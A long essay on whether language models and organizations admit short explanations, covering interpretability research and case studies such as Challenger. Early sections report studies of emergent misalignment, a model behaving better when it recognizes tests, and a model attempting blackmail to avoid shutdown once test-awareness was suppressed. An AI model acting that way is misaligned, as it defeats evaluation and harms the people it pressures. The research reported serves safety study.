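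Broadly bad behavior after narrow training is a more surprising example. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 code examples with undisclosed security holes. The trained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time on selected questions unrelated to code, while the original model almost never did. Nothing in the training data mentioned the topics of these questions, and one could easily have supposed that the training had disturbed thousands of separate habits.

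In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reported something much simpler. They compared the model's features before and after such training and identified a "toxic persona" feature, which in ordinary text responds to the words of morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made a normal model misbehave, and weakening it in a misaligned model reduced the bad behavior. Training on a few hundred examples of good behavior undid most of the damage. In a smaller open model, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) used a direction found in one badly trained version to suppress the misbehavior in versions trained on different data.

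So the breadth of the effect has a short explanation. The training moved the model toward a kind of character that it already represented, and that character influences its answers on every subject. This is the situation in which one upstream quantity drives thousands of small contributions. In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) tested how well such quantities predict behavior. In two small models, they measured how far various kinds of training had moved the activations along directions for evil, flattery and making things up. The shifts correlated with the resulting behavior at between 0.76 and 0.97, so they accounted for roughly 58 to 94 percent of the variation in behavior between trained versions.

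This is still pattern prediction. Someone who knows how far the persona has shifted can estimate how often a model will answer badly, but the shift alone does not determine which questions it will answer badly.

### A coarse variable made of words

Each persona direction concerns one trait that researchers chose in advance. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for a more general variable in Anthropic's Claude models. They investigated which parts of the activations represent things the model could put into words if asked.

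Their tool, the *Jacobian lens*, measures how a small change in the activations at one layer would shift the activations at the final layer, at the same position in the text and at later ones. They averaged this effect over 1,000 prompts:

J = average of (change in final activations) / (change in activations at this layer).

Multiplying a layer's activations by J and then applying the model's usual output step gives a score to every fragment in the vocabulary. A word scores high if these activations would, on average, make the model more likely to say it at some point. The averaging removes effects specific to one prompt. Gurnee and colleagues use the term *J-space* for the set of activations that can be built from a few of these word directions.

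In the middle layers, about 25 word directions are active at a typical position. With a vocabulary of 100,000 fragments, naming them takes at most about 415 bits, or 52 characters. The list describes the activations very poorly, never accounting for more than 10 percent of their variance, but it is much better at explaining how the model reaches some of its answers.

For example, Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. The word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens detects it in the middle layers. When the researchers replaced the spider direction with the ant direction and changed nothing else, the model answered 6. They repeated this on 50 questions that need an unstated intermediate step, picking the replacement at random from the same category. The expected new answer ranked first in 54 percent of trials on Haiku 4.5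 and 70 percent on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

These swaps would work even if the J-space were only one of many places where the model stores the intermediate step. Gurnee and colleagues therefore built a representation of each concept without the lens and split it into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. They swapped each part separately in two experiments. In one, the model thought of an item, such as a sport, and then named it. In the other, it answered questions that required an intermediate step.

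| What the researchers swapped | Naming: new item among top five outputs | Intermediate step: expected new answer on top |
|---|---|---|
| Word directions from the lens | 88% | 60% |
| Part inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The part inside the J-space accounted for only 6 to 7 percent of the representation's variance in the naming experiment and roughly 10 to 15 percent in the other. The last row matters most for the comparison with weather. Rearranging the molecules in a volume of air does not change a forecast if the pressure and temperature stay the same. Similarly, changing most of what represents "spider" made little difference to the answer as long as the J-space stayed the same.

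Many other behaviors do not depend on the J-space. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the activations. The model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. In another test, they removed the ten strongest word directions at every position, sparing words the model was about to say. At the heaviest setting, accuracy on questions with an intermediate step fell to nearly zero, while scores on multiple-choice knowledge questions and on judging sentiment hardly changed. Gurnee and colleagues say they cannot predict whether a given task will use the J-space.

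One of their experiments bears on weak contributions. They replaced a country's name in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" with a mixture of two countries' input numbers, and varied the proportions. In the early layers, the activations changed smoothly with the mixture. From a little over a third of the way through the network, they stayed close to one country or the other and switched sharply between the two. If models often do this, many small influences disappear before they reach the output, and everything after the switch has a shorter explanation. But when the mixture is nearly even, explaining why it tipped toward one country might still require all of those influences. The experiment covered only 16 pairs of countries.

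### How far the result extends

Anthropic invited outside researchers to assess the work and published their replies as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team, is convinced that models have some kind of working memory for intermediate results and that the lens gives partial access to it. He is less sure of the more detailed claims about its structure, which might not hold in other models.

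Nanda's group repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6, an open model with 27 billion weights. Tests with several languages and with misspelled words succeeded. Tests on poetry and arithmetic failed, which Nanda thinks could be due to his group's mistakes or to Qwen being a weaker model. On questions with an intermediate step, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the step, so those results gave no evidence that Qwen was using the step, perhaps because the questions were too easy.

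Nanda also distinguishes finding a model's variables from finding its algorithm. The lens finds only the variables, much as a thermometer measures the temperature but does not predict how it will change. When Opus 4.5 calculates (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens detects 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers. This is good evidence about the order of the steps, but it does not explain how the model doubles 21 to get 42.

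The lens also misses concepts that no single fragment names. Listing the J-space at one position in one layer takes only 52 characters, but listing it at a thousand positions in each of 25 layers would take 1.3 million, so someone still has to choose which lists to read.

### The biological view

Chris Olah and his colleagues at Anthropic compare their subject with biology rather than meteorology. A short training procedure produces complicated mechanisms, much as the simple principle of evolution produces intricate organisms. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes the attempt to map these mechanisms. On this view, the length of a circuit diagram is no reason to give up on it, since biologists have worked out what many of the thousands of kinds of protein in a cell do.

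Biology also has coarse variables, but people found many of them by taking organisms apart. A doctor can explain fainting by low blood pressure without mentioning cells. Doctors trust that explanation partly because anatomists dissected hearts and valves and worked out how blood circulates.

The same is true of some coarse variables in networks. The OpenAI researchers found the toxic persona with a sparse autoencoder, one of the tools that Hendrycks and Hiscott count among the failures of the bottom-up approach. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer a method that does not need such tools, and they point out that sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. But that test had a known target. When researchers do not know what they are looking for, they can find candidates in an inventory of parts.

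*You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) objects to the pessimism in the complexity argument, criticizing Hinton, as well as Hendrycks and Hiscott, for implying that complex behavior may never be explainable. Futrell and Mahowald think linguists have already found many of the right high-level concepts for one large part of what language models do, such as the rules for case endings and the link between a question word and the gap it fills later in the sentence. Researchers have used these concepts to predict how models judge unfamiliar sentences and to find matching structure in the models' activations.

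Futrell and Mahowald concede that models' analyses of sentences can be wrong and do not always generalize to new cases the way people's do. Their argument is still a good reply to the claim that size rules out theory, but a weaker reply to the recommendation that researchers start at a higher level, since linguists do that.

### Usefulness without a full account

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind gave up complete reverse-engineering as its main aim in 2025. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that the team was disappointed with progress, including its own. Sparse dictionaries still had substantial errors that showed no sign of going away, and self-repair made it hard to interpret experiments that remove parts of a model. The team now picks a practical problem, tries the simplest methods first, and measures success on a task with a clear result.

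Its main example is an audit of Sonnet 4.5. On Anthropic's existing tests, the rate of misaligned behavior had fallen to zero, but the model had become good at recognizing tests. When researchers subtracted a direction for that recognition, the rate rose to about 8 percent. They got the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

The Google DeepMind team regrets spending much of 2024 reducing the reconstruction error of its sparse autoencoders, because nobody knew what a given error meant for practical uses. It had expected, for instance, that classifiers built from a few readable features would work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. The team still recommends sparse autoencoders for discovering things nobody thought to look for.

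This argument is persuasive about where to spend effort, but it has less bearing on whether short explanations exist. Mechanics can fix many cars without knowing thermodynamics, but their success is not evidence about whether engines obey simple laws. Google DeepMind claims only that ambitious work is one bet among several, not that it is hopeless. Barez and colleagues likewise list the pragmatic and ambitious approaches as two of six current orientations in the field.

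### Averages and rare failures

Coarse laws are least reliable for rare behavior, where the stakes may be highest. Suppose that a model misbehaves whenever some coarse variable rises more than five standard deviations above its mean, as researchers have estimated them, and that the variable follows a bell curve. The researchers would expect this about once in 3.5 million conversations. If the true standard deviation is 10 percent larger than their estimate, it happens nearly ten times as often. The same error would hardly affect their predictions of typical behavior.

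Testing has the same weakness. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 six versions of a scenario in which it could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. It did so in none of 180 runs. Even if the runs were independent, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.7 percent. When the researchers removed directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario", the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. The earlier result had depended partly on the model recognizing that the scenario was artificial. Nanda cautions that removing those directions may also have kept the model from writing such words, which would affect its later reasoning.

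Rare events can follow coarse laws. Engineers estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records by studying how the largest values grow with the length of the record. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to language models. They estimated the probability of a bad answer for each of many queries and found that the highest of these probabilities grew in a regular way with the number of queries. They used this trend to forecast risks over up to a thousand times more queries than they had tested. Such forecasts assume that future queries come from the same source as the tested ones, which is not the case when someone deliberately searches for a harmful input.

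### What would show that coarse laws suffice

Researchers could test a proposed set of coarse variables by holding them fixed and altering everything else in the activations. If the behavior stays the same, it does not depend on the details the variables leave out. The J-space came close to passing this test on questions with an intermediate step. In the opposite experiment, researchers changed the language in the J-space and left the rest of the activations alone, and the model still continued the Spanish passage in Spanish. The J-space's entry for the language therefore does not control which language the model continues in.

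The variables' current values should also be enough to predict their next values, as the pressure, wind and temperature of neighboring cells are in a weather model. Nobody can yet calculate the J-space words at one layer from those at the previous layer without running the network. Predictions should hold for new models too, and researchers should preferably write them down before testing. Persona directions have passed a limited version of this test across different training sets, while the J-space has had mixed results on the first outside model tested.

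Comparing short and long accounts of a behavior would be more informative than finding one account that works. Researchers could predict the behavior from the best five variables, then from 50, 500 and 5,000, and record the accuracy each time, scoring rare and dangerous cases separately. If accuracy is high with five variables and barely rises after that, a coarse law is enough. If every additional thousand variables improves accuracy slightly, the behavior has no good short account in terms of those variables, even if its average is easy to predict. A handful of variables may well predict ordinary answers even when no manageable number predicts the exceptions.

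## How can an organization produce an outcome that nobody decided on?

Economists used a coarse variable, the price, to explain what large groups do long before anyone looked for coarse variables in language models. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) considers what happens when tin becomes scarcer. The firms that buy tin don't need to know whether a mine has closed or manufacturers have found a new use for the metal. They see a higher price and use less tin, and some switch to substitutes, which then become more expensive too. The world's consumption of tin falls, though nobody decided that it should and few of the people involved know why.

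Hayek opposed central planning because no planner could collect all the knowledge an economy depends on. Much of it concerns passing local circumstances, such as which freighter is about to sail half empty. Knowledge is also dispersed within a company. An engineer may know that a part is weak while a salesperson knows that a customer will overload it. Most requests between departments have no price to convey such knowledge, so the part may break before anyone connects the two facts.

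An outcome can have a short explanation even if nobody chose it and no participant understood it at the time. In both cases, an outsider could explain the outcome in one sentence, by saying that tin became scarce or that the customer put too much weight on a weak part.

### Departments as rooms

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) gave a reason to expect short explanations of organizations even when knowledge is dispersed. He imagines a well-insulated building with thick walls between rooms and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. Temperature differences between cubicles in the same room halve every hour, while differences between rooms halve every two days. After six hours, less than 2 percent of the initial differences within each room remain, compared with about 92 percent of those between rooms. From then on, one thermometer per room is enough to describe the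 building's temperatures.

We can write the same idea as a table of numbers rᵢⱼ, the rate at which heat flows from cubicle i to cubicle j per degree of difference. If the table lists cubicles from the same room next to each other, the large numbers form square blocks along the diagonal, and every number outside the blocks is below some small limit ε. Simon calls such a system *nearly decomposable*. Each part behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and depends on them only through totals or averages in the long run.

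Simon thought departments were much like rooms, because most people in an organization deal mainly with a few colleagues. A company of 1,000 people contains 499,500 pairs. If it has twenty departments of fifty, there are only 190 pairs of departments, and 1,225 pairs of people within each department. An investigator could explain most events by describing how the departments affected one another, then looking inside one or two of them.

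Simon also argued that systems built this way should be common, using a parable about two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 parts. One builds stable units of ten parts and then combines them. The other builds each watch as a single unit, so he has to start again whenever a customer telephones. If the chance of an interruption is one in a hundred for each part, Simon estimates that the second watchmaker takes about 4,000 times as long per watch. An exact calculation gives about 2,000, which still supports his argument. Companies often grow the way the first watchmaker builds, by adding teams that already work.

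Summaries by department fail when a weak link between departments has a large effect. Heat flow is proportional to the difference in temperature, so a poor conductor carries little heat, but one short message from the legal department can stop a product launch. *Simon on complexity* (2013), a blog post on his later work, identifies this kind of non-linearity as a problem for near-decomposability. Averages can also mislead, because knowledge doesn't even out across a department the way temperature does when warm and cold air mix. If one person out of fifty knows about a fault, the department's response isn't one fiftieth of what it would be if everyone knew.

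Some units also have strong links to nearly all the others. Simon had to make an exception for consumers in his description of the economy, and a company's finance office may be another. He noted that an outline leaves out relations between details of different parts. An investigator who asks every department for a summary may therefore get accurate summaries and still miss the connection that mattered. Simon left open how much of the world is hierarchical and how much only seems so because people fail to notice the parts that are not.

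### Decisions as garbage cans

Near-decomposability describes who interacts with whom, and it works best when those interactions stay fairly stable. In *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice*, Cohen, March and Olsen (1972) studied organizations where they don't, above all universities. In what they call an *organized anarchy*, goals are vague or inconsistent, members don't understand how the organization gets its results, and people drift in and out of decisions.

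Cohen and colleagues describe four largely independent streams in an organization: problems, solutions, participants and *choice opportunities*, which are occasions when the organization is expected to decide something, such as a vacancy or a contract. A solution may come before its problem, which is the reverse of how people usually picture a decision. For example, someone who wants the organization to buy a computer may look for a use for it. Cohen and colleagues compare each choice opportunity to a garbage can, into which people throw whatever problems and solutions they have at the time, so the outcome depends heavily on what else is going on in the organization.

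They turned part of this theory into a computer program. Each run has ten choices, twenty problems and ten participants, and lasts for twenty periods. In each period, the program

1. adds any new choices and problems (one choice and two problems per period for the first ten periods);
2. assigns each problem to whichever choice open to it was closest to completion at the end of the previous period;
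3. assigns each participant to a choice by the same rule;
4. multiplies the participants' energy by 0.6 and adds the result to what they have already spent on each choice;
5. completes a choice if the energy spent on it is at least the total required by the problems now attached to it.

Participants can then make a decision in three ways. In *resolution*, they put in enough energy to solve the problems attached to the choice. In *oversight*, they make the choice quickly, while the problems are attached to other choices. In *flight*, the problems move to a more attractive choice, and the original decision becomes easy because it no longer has to solve them.

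Suppose a committee is trying to fill a vacancy, but disputes over teaching loads and office space become attached to the decision, and each takes 2.2 units of energy to resolve. After the committee has used 3 units, a budget meeting starts to look closer to a conclusion, and both disputes move there. The committee can now fill the vacancy at once, although it has settled neither dispute. Its members may not know why they can now easily make a decision they couldn't make last month.

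Cohen and colleagues varied how much energy the problems needed, which problems could attach to which choices, which participants could work on which choices, and how energy was divided among the participants. Three settings for each of these four variables made 81 kinds of organization. They ran each kind with four orders of arrival, making 324 runs. Even under the heaviest load, the participants had 66 units of energy, just enough to solve every problem.

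On average, the simulated organizations made nine of their ten choices but solved fewer than eight of their twenty problems. The table shows how the load affected them.

| Load | Energy needed per problem | Choices made by resolution | Choices made by flight or oversight | Periods spent on open choices, all choices together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 1.1 | 55% | 45% | 19.5 |
| Moderate | 2.2 | 30% | 70% | 32.9 |
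| Heavy | 3.3 | 36% | 64% | 46.1 |

These figures slightly overstate resolution, because Cohen and colleagues also used that label when some problems left a choice and participants solved the rest.

Important choices were less likely to solve problems than unimportant ones. Among choices that arrived early in organizations with a hierarchy, participants made 86 percent of the important ones by flight or oversight, compared with 54 percent of the unimportant ones. Cohen and colleagues connect this with real organizations, where important choices "often appear to just happen". Participants and problems also tended to follow each other from one choice to the next, so people would feel that they were always working on the same problems without getting anywhere.

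They applied the model to universities, and the result shows how easily a false explanation could arise. They assumed that a shortage of money would first increase a university's load and change its structure, and that some of these effects would later fade. For large, rich universities, the model then predicted that the share of decisions made by resolution would fall from 68 to 21 percent and recover to 65 percent. They joked that magazines would soon carry articles about how President X had guided University Y to peace and progress. In the model, the recovery happens whatever the president does. They admit that the prediction depends on many assumptions, but the warning against crediting whoever was in charge holds even if those assumptions are wrong.

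### A short account of why single decisions lack one

The garbage can model uses only a few rules to explain why an organization might make most of its decisions without solving the problems attached to them, and why more work makes matters worse. This is a pattern prediction in Hayek's sense, so it doesn't explain why a particular committee filled a vacancy in March. That may have depended on what else was on everyone's agenda.

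Inside the simulation, even a single decision has a compact description. The order in which everything arrives takes about 73 bits to record, and the type of organization takes about six more. Together with the program, those bits, roughly ten characters of text, determine the whole history. But the only general way to use them is to run the program, and a small change in the order of arrival can send problems and participants to different choices. Investigators of a real university have neither the program nor a list of arrivals. With careful work they may reconstruct one decision, but the result would be a history of one crowded month that would help little with the next decision.

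This argument applies to real organizations only as far as the model resembles them. In *Recycling the Garbage Can*, Bendor, Moe and Shotts (2001) reran the program and found that its agents move in lockstep, which is very different from the fluid process the verbal theory describes. They conclude that the theory and the simulation are incompatible, that later work made many of the problems worse, and that the theory needs a fundamental overhaul.

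The lockstep is unsurprising under the program's rules, because if everyone may work on everything, ten participants who all look for the choice closest to completion will tend to pick the same one. The simulation also has no separate solutions. In the main runs, Cohen and colleagues replaced the stream of solutions with the constant 0.6, so the theory's best-known idea, that solutions go looking for problems, did not contribute to the results.

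Johan Olsen, one of the model's creators, replied in the same issue of the journal with *Garbage Cans, New Institutionalism, and the Study of Politics* (2001). He calls the proposed rescue alien to the spirit of the work and closer to "unproductive tribal warfare" than to recent attempts to explore the limits of explaining politics by means and ends. This is a reasonable objection to forcing every theory of organizations into one mold, but it does not affect the result about lockstep, which anyone can check by running the program.

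*Crocodile Tears Lie Thick on the Page of the American Political Science Review* (Healy, 2010) quotes another defender, who counts the critics among the "realists", people who assume that rules exist because powerful people want them carried out. When practice differs from the rules, a realist concludes that someone is cheating or negligent. People do make this assumption about organizations, and it can lead them to look for a hidden decision where there was none. But cheating and negligence are common, so an investigator has to check for them before concluding that nobody decided.

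Later versions of the model address some of the criticism. Fioretti and Lomi (2010), in *Passing the buck in the garbage can model of organizational choice*, let members pass difficult problems to colleagues as well as postpone them, and still found that most decisions solved no problem. Critics had also complained that the original was deterministic, so Glynn, Greve and Rao (2020), in *Relining the garbage can of organizational decision-making*, modeled the arrivals as queues matched at random.

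Two of the 2001 critics, Bendor and Shotts, also reached a conclusion close to the original claim. *Chance, Preferences, and Predictions in Garbage Can Theory* (2012) presents three of their models, with chance events and agents who have preferences and make mistakes. Behavior over short periods could be quite chaotic, but the overall pattern of choices depended in fairly intuitive ways on how much the agents disagreed, what they paid attention to and how often they erred. These results support the distinction between patterns and single decisions better than the 1972 program does. But all of these are models, so they show what simple rules can produce, not how often real committees work this way.

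### Strategies without a strategist

A series of decisions can form a pattern that no one intended. *Of Strategies, Deliberate and Emergent* (Henry Mintzberg and James Waters, 1985) defines a strategy as a pattern in a stream of decisions. A strategy is *deliberate* to the extent that the organization carried out what its leaders intended, and *emergent* to the extent that the pattern arose without such an intention or in spite of one.

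Mintzberg and Waters call a strategy perfectly deliberate only if the organization had detailed intentions beforehand, virtually everyone shared them, and no outside event interfered. They call it perfectly emergent only if people acted consistently over time without any intention to do so. They expect few pure cases of either. In one mixture, the *umbrella strategy*, leaders set broad limits and let others act within them. In another, the *process strategy*, leaders control matters such as hiring and structure but leave the content of the strategy to others. Leaders' decisions about limits, hiring, or structure may therefore lead to a pattern that none of them chose.

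Suppose a company has ten regional managers, and every new contract needs forty hours of paperwork regardless of its value, so each manager starts turning small clients away. Five years later the company serves only large clients, though its board never discussed dropping the small ones. The paperwork is a short explanation for this outcome, and the company can test it by shortening the forms in two regions. The corresponding case in a neural network is one upstream quantity that drives thousands of small contributions.

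If the ten managers instead had unrelated reasons, such as a bad debt in one region and a shortage of staff in another, "the company serves only large clients" is still a short description, but there is no equally short explanation. An executive who tells shareholders that the company chose to focus on large clients would be wrong in both cases. Patterns can also arise by chance, and someone who sorts clients by size, age, industry and distance will probably find one. Checking whether it continues the following year can help show whether it was accidental.

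### One crisis and three models

The Cuban missile crisis is a well-known example in political science of how the explanation of an event changes with the level of analysis. In October 1962, the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and it blockaded the island. Graham Allison explained the crisis in three ways in a 1971 book, which he later revised with Philip Zelikow.

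The first model, the *rational actor*, treats a government as one person who compares the options and picks the best. In this model, the United States chose a blockade because it was firmer than a protest, less dangerous than an air strike, and left the next move to the Soviet side. The second model treats a government as a collection of organizations that follow routines. It helps to explain why American analysts could recognize the missile sites from the air. Soviet crews built them much as they did at home and made little effort to hide them. The third model, *governmental politics*, explains decisions as the result of bargaining among officials with different jobs, information and influence. Several of President Kennedy's advisers first favored an air strike, but support moved toward a blockade as they argued and the Air Force declined to promise that it could destroy every missile.

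Allison uses a different word for what a government does in each of his three models. He calls it a choice in the first, an output in the second and a resultant in the third. In physics, a resultant is the combined effect of several forces, and a government's resultant may match nobody's first preference.

The three accounts often answer different questions. Routines better explain why the sites were so visible than why Kennedy chose a blockade. A rational-actor explanation of the blockade fits into a paragraph, while the political one has to cover what a dozen or more people wanted, knew and conceded. But the shorter account is easy to fit to almost any result. If Kennedy had ordered an air strike, a historian could have explained that as the best option too, by assuming that he cared more about removing the missiles quickly. To count as a short explanation of the blockade, the account has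 to specify his aims independently of his choice and predict what he would have done in other circumstances.

The models are less precise than their fame suggests. In *Rethinking Allison's Models*, Bendor and Hammond (1992) examined the internal logic of all three and concluded that they need substantial reformulation. The comparison is therefore better evidence that one event can have several partial explanations than that there are exactly three levels. In an epigraph to the second edition of Allison and Zelikow's *Essence of Decision*, Alexis de Tocqueville writes that some people always look for general causes, while others, absorbed in daily events, attribute everything to particular incidents. He thought both were probably mistaken.

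### Many hands

When an outcome is harmful, people want to know who is responsible as well as how it happened. The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) argues in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions, and in so many ways, that it is hard even in principle to identify who is morally responsible for the result. He calls this *the problem of many hands*.

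Suppose a council approves a dangerous project by 60 votes to 40. If any one supporter had voted against it, it would still have passed by 59 to 41. Every supporter can truthfully claim that their vote made no difference, yet the 60 votes together are the reason the project passed. If we check only whether the outcome would have changed without a given person, we will find nobody responsible. Removing one part of a neural network can mislead us in the same way when that part has a backup, because the output stays the same even though the part helped produce it.

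Thompson considers two common ways to assign responsibility for such outcomes and rejects both as general solutions. The first holds whoever is at the top of the hierarchy responsible. This is simple, but that person may have had no control over the outcome, and subordinates who had some control escape blame. The second holds the whole organization responsible. This fails to distinguish an official who pushed for the policy from one who resisted it, and it may leave nobody with a reason to behave differently next time.

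He argues that individuals remain responsible. An official bears some responsibility if their action or omission contributed to the outcome and they did not act out of excusable ignorance or under compulsion. The contribution does not have to be decisive, so "someone else would have done it" is a poor excuse, since each of a hundred willing replacements could use it. Ignorance is a better excuse, but only if the official had no good reason to know. Someone who runs a procedure and should have foreseen that it would cause a certain kind of harm can be responsible for a particular case they never heard about. On this view, an official does not become less responsible just because more people share the responsibility.

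This is a convincing reply to officials who use the number of people involved as an excuse. It has less force when every contribution was small, reasonable and made in ignorance of the rest. If 500 clerks each grant one exception to a safety rule, and the exceptions are dangerous only in combination, Thompson's conditions may excuse all 500. Under his approach, the next people to examine are those who designed the system or should have been counting the exceptions. If nobody could have foreseen the danger, there may be no one to blame, even though the number of exceptions easily explains the harm.

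Someone can also be to blame when nobody can explain a decision. If a bank manager orders staff to delete all notes on refused loans, the manager is to blame when nobody can work out a year later why the bank refused a particular applicant. Much the same is true of a director who keeps using a process after hearing several times that it produces decisions nobody can explain.

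## What have investigators found when no one could explain what an organization did?

People often call an organization's behavior inexplicable before anyone has examined it for long. The loss of the space shuttle Challenger, the shootdown of two American helicopters over Iraq and a court dispute over Facebook's data are fairer tests of whether such behavior can be explained, because investigators in each case could demand records and question the people involved.

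### The decision to launch Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board. The physical cause has a short explanation. Rubber-like seals called O-rings closed the joints between segments of the shuttle's solid-fuel boosters. Cold makes O-rings stiff, and at the launch temperature of 36°F, the seals in one joint of the right booster let hot gas escape. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, known as the Rogers Commission, found no sign that any other part of the shuttle had contributed.

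The Commission also gave a short account of the decision to launch. The officials who made it did not know about the recent history of O-ring damage, or that Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had at first advised against launching below 53°F. If they had known all the facts, they would very probably have waited. This account describes what happened and also makes a claim about what would have happened otherwise.

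Testimony showed where the engineers' warning stopped. On the evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers advised NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center by telephone not to launch below 53°F, the O-ring temperature on the coldest earlier flight. Gas had blown past seals on that flight and blackened the grease behind them. A Marshall official said the advice appalled him, but he would not launch against it. Thiokol's staff then left the call for about half an hour. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued for a delay until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior manager told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol then returned to the call and recommended launching. Stanley Reinartz, who managed the shuttle project at Marshall, decided not to report the matter to the program's top officials.

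Lund later explained that he had changed his mind because he and his colleagues could not prove that the boosters would fail. Before that evening, Thiokol had always had to show that they were ready to fly. The next morning, Rockwell, which built the orbiter, told NASA it could not assure that a launch was safe with so much ice on the pad. NASA's managers did not take this as an objection. The ice did no harm, but a second company had raised a different danger and met the same demand for proof, which is some evidence that the reversed burden of proof was a pattern and not limited to one telephone call.

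A one-page analysis could also have given the engineers a short explanation of the damage that evening, but nobody had done one. When Boisjoly blamed the cold, someone pointed out that a flight at 75°F had also had soot behind a seal. This comparison left out the flights without damage. When those are included, all four of the coldest flights had damage, compared with three of about twenty warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of damage on all four of the coldest flights would have been less than 1 in 200.

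### How damage became acceptable

The short account leaves out why people who did know about the damage kept approving flights. In 1985, Marshall's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, placed a formal constraint on launches because of the O-rings, then waived it for six flights in a row. The waivers look like rule-breaking to keep to a schedule, and the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported the Commission's findings that way, citing ignored rules and "unrelenting pressure" for more flights.

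The sociologist Diane Vaughan began with the same suspicion. *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (Vaughan, 1998) discusses the general form of this explanation, the *amoral calculator*, who weighs costs and benefits and knowingly does wrong. But after months with the hearing transcripts, she realized that the supposed violations were consistent with NASA's own rules, as she told Davies (1996) in *Risk in the rules*. She then spent eight more years on the case and concluded in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the launch was a mistake and not misconduct.

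In her account, the acceptable limit moved a little at a time. When an O-ring came back damaged, engineers studied the damage and compared it with their tests. Thiokol had found, for example, that a ring could still seal with an eighth of an inch cut out of it. Engineers and managers judged the damage tolerable and were no longer surprised by the next damaged ring. Even Boisjoly had accepted this reasoning for flights within the range of earlier experience. The main chart he used to argue against the launch also gave the reasons for continuing to fly.

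A run of successes made each step look more reasonable than it was. Even if every launch had a one in 25 chance of disaster, the shuttle would have had about a 38 percent chance of completing its first 24 flights safely, so that record was weak evidence that the risk was lower.

Vaughan told Davies that her book is long because "the explanation lies in the complexity". It runs to 575 pages, more than a quarter of them notes and other end matter. Yet most people know it for three words, *normalization of deviance*, her term for how people inside an organization come to see as normal what outsiders would see as deviant. The Commission had already described something close to this in one sentence, saying that managers failed to recognize the faulty joint as a problem, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable risk.

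### What does "normalization of deviance" predict?

The label is itself a short explanation, so its predictions should differ from those of its rivals. If managers were amoral calculators, investigators should find that they privately thought the joint too dangerous to fly. If deviance had become normal, the people who knew most about the joint should have believed their own reassurances and written down their reasons. Boisjoly's chart supports Vaughan, but other evidence fits both accounts. For example, the final readiness papers for Challenger did not mention the O-rings, either because someone wanted to hide the problem or because nobody reports what everyone considers normal.

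Astronomy describes another rival explanation, *groupthink*, in which members of a group suppress doubts to preserve harmony. It was the leading explanation among social scientists until Vaughan's book appeared. It fits the engineers who stayed silent during the half hour Thiokol spent off the line, but not the two who kept objecting.

Vaughan's label fit one later accident well. In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after foam broke off its fuel tank and struck a wing. Foam had come off on many earlier flights, and NASA had come to treat it mostly as a maintenance matter. Vaughan had published her account seven years before, so she could not have tailored it to this accident. But nobody had used it to identify foam as the next danger, and 87 missions had landed safely between the two disasters. NASA presumably accepted other flaws in those years that never mattered. Her label lets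 us predict that organizations will get used to warning signs, but not which signs are serious or when one will lead to an accident.

Vaughan thinks the principle applies to everything from NASA to a family. That breadth makes it memorable but hard to refute. A stronger test would list the flaws that many organizations tolerate, record how far each departs from the original standard, and check years later whether larger departures were followed by more accidents.

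Shortening the book further can also change its meaning. PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a notice for people who work on patient safety, lists three causes: schedule pressure, knowledge stuck in separate parts of the organization, and a culture that minimized or dismissed unwelcome results. "Dismissed" suggests carelessness, but Vaughan claims that careful engineers studied the results and still reached the wrong conclusion.

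### The helicopters nobody was expecting

On April 14, 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The weather was clear, and the crew of an Air Force radar plane, an AWACS, was responsible for controlling both flights. According to Snook's *Friendly Fire* (2000), investigators spent almost two years on the case with virtually unlimited resources and found no culprit. One official familiar with the inquiries counted more than 130 separate mistakes. The Air Force court-martialed a single officer from the AWACS, and the court acquitted him.

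The short account is that the fighter pilots mistook the Black Hawks for Iraqi Hind helicopters. This is true, but it leaves out why nothing else stopped them:

- The day's flight orders contained no details of the helicopters' flight, so, as The National Interest's *Tragedy* recounts, the AWACS controller passed none on and the pilots did not know that friendly helicopters were there.
- The helicopters' transponders, which answer electronic challenges, were set to the wrong code for that area.
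- The fighters and the helicopters were using different radio frequencies.
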